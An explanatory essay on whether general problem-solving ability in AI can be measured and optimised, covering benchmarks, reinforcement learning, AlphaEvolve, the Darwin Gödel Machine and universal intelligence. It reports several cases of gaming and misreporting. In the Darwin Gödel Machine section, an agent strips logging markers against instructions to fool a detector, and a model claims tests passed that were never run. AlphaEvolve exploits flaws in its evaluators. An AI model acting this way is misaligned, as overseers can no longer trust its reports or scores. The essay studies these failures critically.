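# Measuring general problem-solving ability in AI so that it can be optimised: the argument and its limits

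## The argument in four steps, and the terms it needs

General problem-solving ability is the capacity to do well across many different kinds of task, including tasks that a system has had no chance to prepare for. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) would like a numerical measure of it, which would let them compare systems. Machine learning is largely a collection of methods for raising or lowering a number, so if the measure were good, developers could perhaps also train systems to score well on it and get general ability as the result, without first having a theory of how intelligence works.

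The argument has no standard statement, but several writers have supplied parts of it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, writes that in the history of deep learning "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized". His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have had answers that are easy to check, and AI systems have gone on to solve them. From this he draws a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to check, and he lists five conditions that make checking easy. Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, a short paper for the AGI-2009 conference, starts from the idea that a formal definition of intelligence can give developers "a well-defined goal". ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, similarly argues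 on its website, in *ARC-AGI Series*, that deliberate progress towards more intelligent systems requires "an appropriate feedback signal", and so a rigorous measure.

Wei's claim is the boldest of these, but it applies to individual tasks. He expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger on tasks that are easy to check than on other tasks. Extending his law to general ability requires further premises and a few terms to state them.

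### Benchmarks, training sets and held-out tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The definition in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI testing, also requires that people take the tasks to represent something larger, either a kind of task or ability in general. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects, scored by the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and that around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which limits legitimate scores to about 93%. A gap of one or two points between top models may therefore be noise.

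A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes them in small steps, each in the direction that improves a score on a collection of examples called the training set. To optimise a score is to search in this way for the settings that make it as high, or as low, as possible. Developers also optimise in a looser sense, by selection. If a company builds ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark result, it has pushed the score up even if none of the ten was trained on the benchmark.

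A model that has already seen the test questions may simply reproduce the answers, so researchers keep some tasks, called the held-out test set, out of training. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. The public version has 20 papers with detailed grading rubrics, and the team kept a further set for internal use.

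Wei points out that the separation does not matter in some work. Someone who wants a better solution to a single open problem in geometry can let a system practise on that problem, because one good solution is enough. The separation does matter for general ability, which by definition includes tasks that nobody prepared for, so a score on known tasks is always evidence about ability beyond those tasks.

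The quality of that evidence depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A written driving exam has fair construct validity for knowledge of road signs and much less for steering. The problem is worse with AI, because a test designed for people relies on facts about people that may not hold for machines. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a machine that passes the bar exam may be unable to do what a person with the same score could do.

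### The four premises

The full argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. General ability is one quantity.
2. Researchers can measure it.
3. Developers can drive a measured score up.
4. The ability rises with the score.

A wall thermometer shows how the argument can fail at its last step. Temperature is one quantity, the thermometer measures it, and anyone can make the reading go up. Heating the room raises the reading, but so does holding a lighter under the bulb, which leaves the room cold.

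Suppose instead that general ability is not one quantity. System A scores 90 on mathematical proofs and 50 on planning, and system B scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 65. If planning counts twice, B leads by about 67 to 63. If no common quantity lies behind the two scores, no fact about the systems determines which weighting is right, and a developer who optimises the average is optimising for whichever weights were chosen. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in nature, and that cognitive abilities can conflict, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but for related reasons plan badly. The same article reports an old finding that counts against her view, that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others.

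Even if general problem-solving ability exists as a quantity, a test might fail to measure it. Two systems could both solve 80% of a set of puzzles, one after practising on a million similar puzzles and the other after practising on none. Their scores would be the same, but most people would expect the unpractised system to do better on an unfamiliar problem. ARC Prize describes this as developers "buying" skill with data or built-in knowledge, and concludes that skill at particular tasks is a poor proxy for intelligence.

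A valid score can also be useless as a target if it takes too long or costs too much to obtain. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to test. Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour attempt at a PaperBench paper with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400, plus $66 for automated grading. Training by trial and error can take very many attempts, and at those 2025 prices, 100,000 graded attempts would have cost roughly $47 million. This is the least permanent of the four obstacles, because prices fall and graders improve.

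The remaining failure is that a developer can raise a score without raising the underlying ability by as much. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *How to game the METR plot*, the pseudonymous writer shash42 observes that most of the tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from a suite whose documentation describes every task. A developer could write practice material for exactly those tasks, or pay a vendor to produce it, and the score would then rise by more than the ability. The post establishes that this is possible and easy, but not that anyone has done it to raise the number. A measure that is valid when published may therefore not stay valid, so the second and fourth premises need separate evidence.

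### Three uses of a measure

People want a measure of general ability for different purposes, which place different demands on it. *A* stands for a system's ability and *S* for its score.

Choosing between systems is the least demanding use. A buyer who wants the more capable of two models only needs the model with the higher *S* to have the higher *A*. Any scale that ranks the models correctly will do, even if differences in *S* aren't proportional to differences in *A*.

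A measure has to meet stricter requirements if it is used to train systems rather than just rank them. A score *S* depends partly on ability *A* and partly on other things, *X*, such as familiarity with the question format or knowledge of leaked answers. *X* may vary little among today's systems, so ranking them by score may give the correct order. But training raises *S* by whatever route is easiest, and if *X* is easier to improve than *A*, training will improve *X*. A measure used for training therefore has to keep tracking ability in systems that nobody has built yet, even when there are easier ways to raise the score. If the score is an average over several fields, it also has to weight them sensibly, because training will trade a loss in one field for a larger gain in another.

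Forecasting requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in the score represent equal differences in the thing measured. If three successive models score 40, 60 and 80, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1,600, 3,600 and 6,400, which preserves the order but makes the second step larger than the first, so progress seems to accelerate. For a forecaster to know which pattern is right, *S* in the notation above must equal *a* + *bA* for some fixed *a* and some positive *b*.

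This difficulty affects current measures of AI progress. Epoch AI combines several dozen benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The essay *General capability* sets a graph of the ECI beside a graph of METR's time horizons. The ECI rises slowly in a roughly straight line while the time horizons rise exponentially, though both are meant to summarise the same few years of progress. Part of the contrast comes from the units. Horizons of one, two, four and eight hours form a steep curve when plotted in hours but a straight line when plotted in doublings. Neither plot shows which unit tracks ability.

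Forecasting would still be difficult with a good scale. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), David Rein of METR distinguishes forecasts from what his interviewer calls a "nowcast", an estimate of how capable systems are now. METR attempts both, but Rein considers good forecasts really hard, because a new technique could change the trend and because the money and computing power behind it may not keep growing. The choice of threshold also matters, because a time horizon describes tasks that a model completes half the time, while someone who hands a model a week of work may want near certainty. METR (2026) holds that estimating horizons at 99% reliability would require much larger and better benchmarks.

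### Whether publishing a measure speeds AI up

A valid measure is as useful to people who fear highly capable AI as to people who want to build it. Rein describes METR's main worry as a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems can do most of the research themselves, and the measurements are meant to show how near that point is. As a rough heuristic, he says that concern would grow a lot at a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week. Measurement also matters for if-then commitments, a kind of safety policy in which a company promises certain precautions if its models reach a certain level of ability. The funder Open Philanthropy notes that these promises rely on accurate evaluations. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI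 for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks.

PaperBench reflects both interests. Starace and colleagues offer it as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also warn that AI able to replicate and extend research could produce more capable systems faster than anyone can assess them. They still released the code so that others could track this ability.

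Publishing a measure of an ability may speed up the development of that ability. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Guthmann, 2026), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Dickens calls faster AI development by far the biggest drawback of benchmarks. He argues that benchmarks make progress more visible, which attracts investment, and help companies learn how to build more powerful systems. Nick Laing adds that a public ranking encourages companies to compete for the top place. Laing thinks the net effect is probably harmful, but stresses how hard it is to determine.

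Dangerous skills show the technical mechanism most clearly. Shevlane and colleagues' *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) calls datasets for testing such skills dual use, because someone else can train a model on them. In Charlie Steiner's thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain*, a co-author of WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, said he would not want anyone to use his work to make a model better at bioweapons. Another participant recalled a defence of one benchmark, that it covered too little of its field to be of much use for training. That defence works only if gains on the test do not spread beyond it, so it would not apply to a test that satisfied all four premises. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors keep some evaluations private, which makes direct training on them harder.

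Keeping the tasks secret does not stop the measurement from encouraging investment, because investors look only at the published number. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay whose author built one of METR's tasks, bases its argument on this effect on investment. It cites partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the one METR tracks. It also compares the time-horizon trend to Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore came to regard that growth as partly self-fulfilling, because chip companies expected their rivals to stay on the curve and invested enough to do the same.

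A LessWrong commenter on the essay objects that METR published its graph only in March 2025, too late to have influenced the models from which it first drew the trend. Rein's account partly supports this objection. Time horizons were already doubling about every four months when his colleagues made the first version of the graph in December 2024, and he thinks, with low confidence, that this rate has continued, so there was no obvious jump after publication. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Rein suspects that rising investment may be sustaining the trend, and according to the essay, the graph attracts investment. Growth might have slowed without the graph, and nobody can observe whether it would have.

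The argument for publishing is that legislators learn more from a public benchmark than developers do, because developers can run their own private tests. Guthmann lists better forecasts, earlier warnings and the groundwork for verifying international treaties among the benefits. Dickens doubted in February 2026 that anyone in power would act on a benchmark result, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies and governments already base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* concedes that the graph seems to inform governments effectively, but objects that investors and AI companies have so far got more use out of it than the public has.

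## How a score is turned into improvement

The third premise is that developers can raise a measured score, and they have three ways to do it. Gradient descent adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce a measured error. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model attempt tasks, rewards the attempts that pass a check, and makes the behaviour behind them more likely. In selection, a researcher or a program makes several variants of a system, scores them and builds on the best. The score must meet different requirements for each method, which limits the measures developers can use.

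### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Gradient descent starts from a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 20%, the loss on that word is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. At 25% it would be about 1.39. For each adjustable number in the model, calculus gives a slope, which is how fast the loss changes as that number rises. If the slope for one number is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01, training lowers that number by 0.005, and the loss falls by about 0.0025. Training adjusts billions of these numbers at once and repeats the process over a vast amount of text.

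Most benchmark scores can't serve as a loss because their slope is zero almost everywhere. An answer to a maths problem, for example, is either right or wrong, and a tiny change to one of the model's parameters usually doesn't change which it is. RL avoids this problem by adjusting the probabilities of the model's answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a verifier, such as an answer key or a suite of software tests, checks whether each attempt is right and gives it a reward. Gradient descent then raises the probability of the attempts that received high rewards.

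A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), decides how strongly to reinforce an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and passes twice, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that mean, is 0.433. The weight on each attempt is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Each pass therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the two passing attempts more likely and the six failures less likely. The same calculation for other results looks like this:

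| Passes out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Weight on a pass | Weight on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to weight | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to weight |

When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens often when problems are much too easy or much too hard for the model. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all attempts fail in about 92% of groups of eight. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are wasted. A test on which a system scores close to zero or close to 100% is therefore almost useless for training that system, however well it measures ability. Developers have to keep finding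 harder problems as the model improves.

The weights depend only on which attempts the verifier passes. An attempt that reaches the right answer by a lucky guess gets the same +1.73 as one that reaches it by reasoning. Checking errors do more damage. If the verifier in the example wrongly passes one of the six failures, the mean rises to 0.375 and that attempt gets a weight of about +1.29 instead of −0.58, so training makes its mistake more common.

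### What makes a score easy to optimise

These calculations account for much of the "verifier's law" that Wei proposes, which ties ease of training to ease of checking. He breaks ease of checking into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: it takes a few seconds to check a solution.
3. Scalable checking: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
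4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank several solutions to one problem by how good they are.

His explanation is that neural networks learn most when they can take many informative gradient steps. Speed and scale allow many steps, and the other conditions make each step more informative. The fifth condition helps when every attempt in a group fails, because eight failed attempts that earn partial credit between 0.1 and 0.4 have unequal rewards, which produce usable weights.

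Continuous reward is the easiest of these conditions for a test of general ability to meet. Wei points out that pass-or-fail results become a graded score when averaged over many problems, and such a test would contain many. Objective truth is available for puzzles, proofs and programs, but people disagree about what makes a good business plan or a fair settlement of a dispute. A test could leave such tasks out, but it would then cover less of what "general" means.

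Fast and scalable checking is harder to achieve across a broad range of tasks. Wei observes that researchers can make a task easier to check by doing work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests. Someone has to repeat that work for each new kind of task before it becomes easier to check.

Low noise is the hardest condition to meet because there are two sources of error. The verifier may mark an answer incorrectly, and even a correctly marked right answer may be poor evidence of general ability. Better answer keys reduce only marking errors. In practice, developers who train on a broad test reward each task separately, so the training signal reflects performance on particular tasks. Whether the system becomes more general depends on how far the improvement carries over to other tasks, which the verifier doesn't check.

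### The common task method

Selection requires less of a score than either kind of training, because it needs only a ranking of finished systems. Whole research fields have used it. According to a 2011 conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the US defence research agency DARPA had organised most of its speech and language research since 1987 around formal scoring of systems on well-defined "common task" problems. *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), by the statistician David Donoho, draws on the linguist Mark Liberman's account of this history and lists the ingredients of the approach: shared training data, teams that compete on the same task, and a referee who scores their entries on data the teams cannot see.

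According to the AAAS abstract, DARPA's scoring began as a guard against fraud, not as an application of a theory about optimisation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that an AI boom had given way to a long "AI winter", and that Charles Wayne restarted American funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. They believe that no other kind of programme could have won funding then. The approach spread from speech recognition to machine translation. In a panel discussion, Doddington (1992) described DARPA's translation programme as built around objective evaluation, which defined the problem as well as measuring progress on it.

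The method improves systems because teams can see which technique scored best and adopt it in their next entry. According to the AAAS abstract, it also lowers barriers to entry and speeds up communication between researchers. The evidence for its success comes mostly from people who took part, and even Doddington's panel spoke of the "perceived" success of the speech programme. No comparable field went without common tasks over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the progress the scoring caused. Still, leaderboards are now routine in speech, language and computer vision research, and their top methods have changed many times.

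### AlphaEvolve

A search program can do the same job without waiting for the next conference. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite computer programs and keeps the rewrites that score well. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, a piece of code that turns any candidate solution into one or more numbers. The system then repeats a cycle:

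1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these and their scores into a prompt, and a language model proposes changes to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it, often starting with cheap tests that weed out the failures.
4. The new program and its score go into the database.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. The language models stay the same throughout.

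AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. It works for complex numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. For 56 years nobody found a general improvement on Strassen's method for ordinary or complex numbers. The number of multiplications is a poor guide for a search, because it is a whole number that almost never falls. Novikov and colleagues therefore also scored each program by the share of random starting points from which it reached its best count. A program could raise this share long before it saved a multiplication, which meets Wei's condition of continuous reward.

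AlphaEvolve improved the best known results for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds the company's own figures for some practical results. A scheduling rule the system discovered recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and a 23% speed-up of one operation shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. In the last case, an AI system optimised part of the process that trains AI systems, though the saving was small.

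The approach also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Google has offered AlphaEvolve as a generally available cloud product since July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) product announcement.

In a larger trial, reported in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that the choice of verifier was critical. One problem was to find how many cylinders can all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders led to faster and more successful searches than the more obvious score, the number of touching cylinders. The team also saw what it calls a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws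 in the checking. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at a finite list of points, the search can find functions that are positive at those points and negative in between.

A good verifier was not enough by itself. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest possible set of points with a certain geometric property. It found only mediocre sets until they told it that a much smaller size was possible. It then found sets of that size under the same scoring rule. Georgiev and colleagues report that advice from an expert in the particular problem almost always improved the results. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding new combinations of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. That judgement applies to a system running on 2025 models.

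Writing the evaluator can also be most of the work. Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions. A developer trying to optimise general ability would probably need closer to months than hours, because general ability has no agreed formula to put in an evaluator.

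### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves a solution to a stated problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same kind of search to an AI agent, which makes it a closer match to the argument about general ability. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Real systems can't produce such proofs in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark score.

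The machine starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the software around it, called the harness. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores or few descendants are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The chosen agent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent then takes the benchmark and enters the archive if it can still edit code. The language model never changes, so all the improvement comes from changes to the harness.

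After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The agents added features to themselves, including finer editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. Two control experiments did worse. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent, so one bad change held back every later agent. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

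The Polyglot score of 38.0% came from 50 tasks that the search had used. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, while the starting agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as on the 50 tasks. A search that picks the best of many candidates tends to pick one that was lucky on the tasks in question, and with only 50 tasks, luck could easily account for the drop of about seven points. More than two-thirds of the apparent gain remained on the full benchmark, so most of the improvement was real.

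Zhang and colleagues then changed the model and the benchmark to see whether the gains would hold. The starting harness scored 19.0% on SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the evolved one scored 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. The team attributes these results to general skill rather than overfitting. The results are good evidence of general skill at editing code, which both benchmarks test.

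The same paper describes a case in which the score went up but the ability did not. The language model tended to make up tool use, such as writing that tests had passed when it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault, with a maximum score of 2. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent removed the markers from the logging code, against its instructions. The detector then found nothing, and the agent scored 2.0 even though the made-up tool use continued.

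That agent was only two modifications away from the starting agent. The best agent that had made a real improvement scored lower, at 1.67, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have chosen the agent that gamed them. The team had hidden the detection code from the agents, and reports that this sort of gaming was more frequent when the code was not hidden.

Even without gaming, the benchmark score may be the wrong quantity to select on. The machine is meant to produce agents that are good at improving agents, and Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that coding scores reflect this ability. Two ancestors of their best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have eliminated that line. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides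 its search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants.

### The record of benchmark scores

The most direct evidence for the third premise is how quickly scores have risen. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a later set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. On the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-written questions from many academic fields, scores have risen from 13.4% to 61.4%.

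The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI published a corrected set after finding errors in 42% of problems across all tiers. A correct solution can count as a failure if the answer key is wrong, so the early score may have been too low. But the correction can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model had correctly solved all of them, its score would still have been below 50%.

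*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best systems. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth models on a benchmark's leaderboard divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

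The index uses the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models all score around 30% would count as saturated. A finding that half of benchmarks are saturated therefore does not mean that AI has solved half of them. The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on how the index handles uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the top model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth scores 88%. With √400, or 20, effective questions, the index is 0.96, in the highest of the study's five bands. With all 400, it is 0.44, in the middle band. When the team used full question counts across its whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them remained in the same band.

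Saturation is less closely linked to a benchmark's age than one might expect if repeated optimisation by developers were the only cause. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. This trend was not statistically significant, but in a model that included other factors, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. The other was size, and larger tests were less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues think repeated optimisation against a fixed target probably contributes, though they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. They also found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether privacy helps.

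Selection bias weakens the inference from this record to "anything measurable can be optimised". Wei himself notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore picked the tests with famous rising curves partly because they were easy to check. The survey of 60 benchmarks has a similar bias. Akhtar and colleagues left out any benchmark without a clear scoring procedure or an up-to-date leaderboard, and those they took from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. Abilities that are slow or expensive to check hardly appear in either record. The evidence fits the claim that developers can raise scores that are cheap, quick and reliable to compute, but it provides little support for extending that claim to other measures.

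A rising score also doesn't show what caused the rise. Developers may have trained on similar problems, or more computing power and better methods may have improved the models independently of the benchmark. Only in the first case did the benchmark drive the improvement. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are narrow in scope, but they are better evidence that a measure can drive improvement, because both systems used scores to choose which programs to keep. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine also included controls.

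Georgiev and colleagues' trial comes closest to a test of whether easy checking is sufficient. Their problems mostly had precise scores, and they set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve equalled the best known result on most of them and improved on several, but on some it fell short of constructions that mathematicians had already found, even though those problems had usable verifiers. This is consistent with Wei's law if "will be solved" means eventually, with better models and more computing, but the law then implies nothing about any particular year. His more specific forecast, that every solvable problem meeting all five conditions will be solved within the next few years, is testable.

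## Universal intelligence: a formula for ability across all environments

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine each optimised a score written for one kind of task. A score for general ability would have to cover every kind. Between 2005 and 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter worked out a formula for such a score, which they called universal intelligence. If the formula is sound, general ability is a single number, so the first premise is true by definition.

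*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that Legg and Hutter began by surveying some 70 informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. Their summary was that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula gives each part of that phrase a mathematical meaning.

### The formula

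An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. Before each toss, the agent guesses how many heads will come up and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Veness think that practically any problem fits this framework, including chess and writing a novel.

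The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- *π* (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- *μ* (mu) is one environment. Σ means that the terms for all environments are added up, and the sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total, so *V* lies between 0 and 1.
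- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Computer scientists call this its Kolmogorov complexity.

2^(−*K*) is the weight of an environment, and each extra bit of program halves it. The weights have to be unequal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. An agent that expects 10 will do better on average if simple environments count for more.

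### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the formula assumes a fixed language. This is the language of a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A generalist earns 0.5 in each environment, and a specialist earns 1 in C and nothing elsewhere. In a second language, the shortest programs for A, B and C are 2, 3 and 1 bits long.

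| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Generalist's score | Specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.4375 | 0.125 |
| Second language | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |

Neither agent has changed, but the specialist now beats the generalist.

Any reference machine can run programs written for another if it first loads a translator, so changing machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. For some purposes, this bound makes the choice of machine a minor problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that when an ideal predictor guesses the next symbol in a computable sequence, a different machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence is. But in universal intelligence *K* is an exponent, so a difference of 2 bits changes a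 weight by a factor of 4, as it did for C, and a difference of 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million.

Hibbard showed that a badly chosen machine can greatly distort scores. For any environment, such as a game of chess that gives a reward of 1 for a win, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" simulates that environment and every other working program must begin with a long run of zeros. Chess then has a weight of one half. If the run is 11 zeros long, all other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. An agent that always wins at chess therefore scores at least 0.5, while one that always loses scores below 0.001 even if it excels at everything else.

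Leike and Hutter reached a stronger result by studying AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given machine. They built a machine that gives a large weight to a trap, an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some arbitrary rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. An agent that starts with these weights as its beliefs will obey the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never finds out that the trap is imaginary, because the trap and the normal environment look the same to an agent that obeys. If the rule is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

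AIXI built for one machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another. Conversely, any rule that a computer can follow scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter note that this includes doing nothing, and they call the measure "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter prove that when the set contains all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes any alternative. An agent with that advantage would have ranked higher under any weights, and so on any machine. Together with Hibbard's construction, the proof means that for any two agents that perform differently, the first ranks higher on one machine and the second on another.

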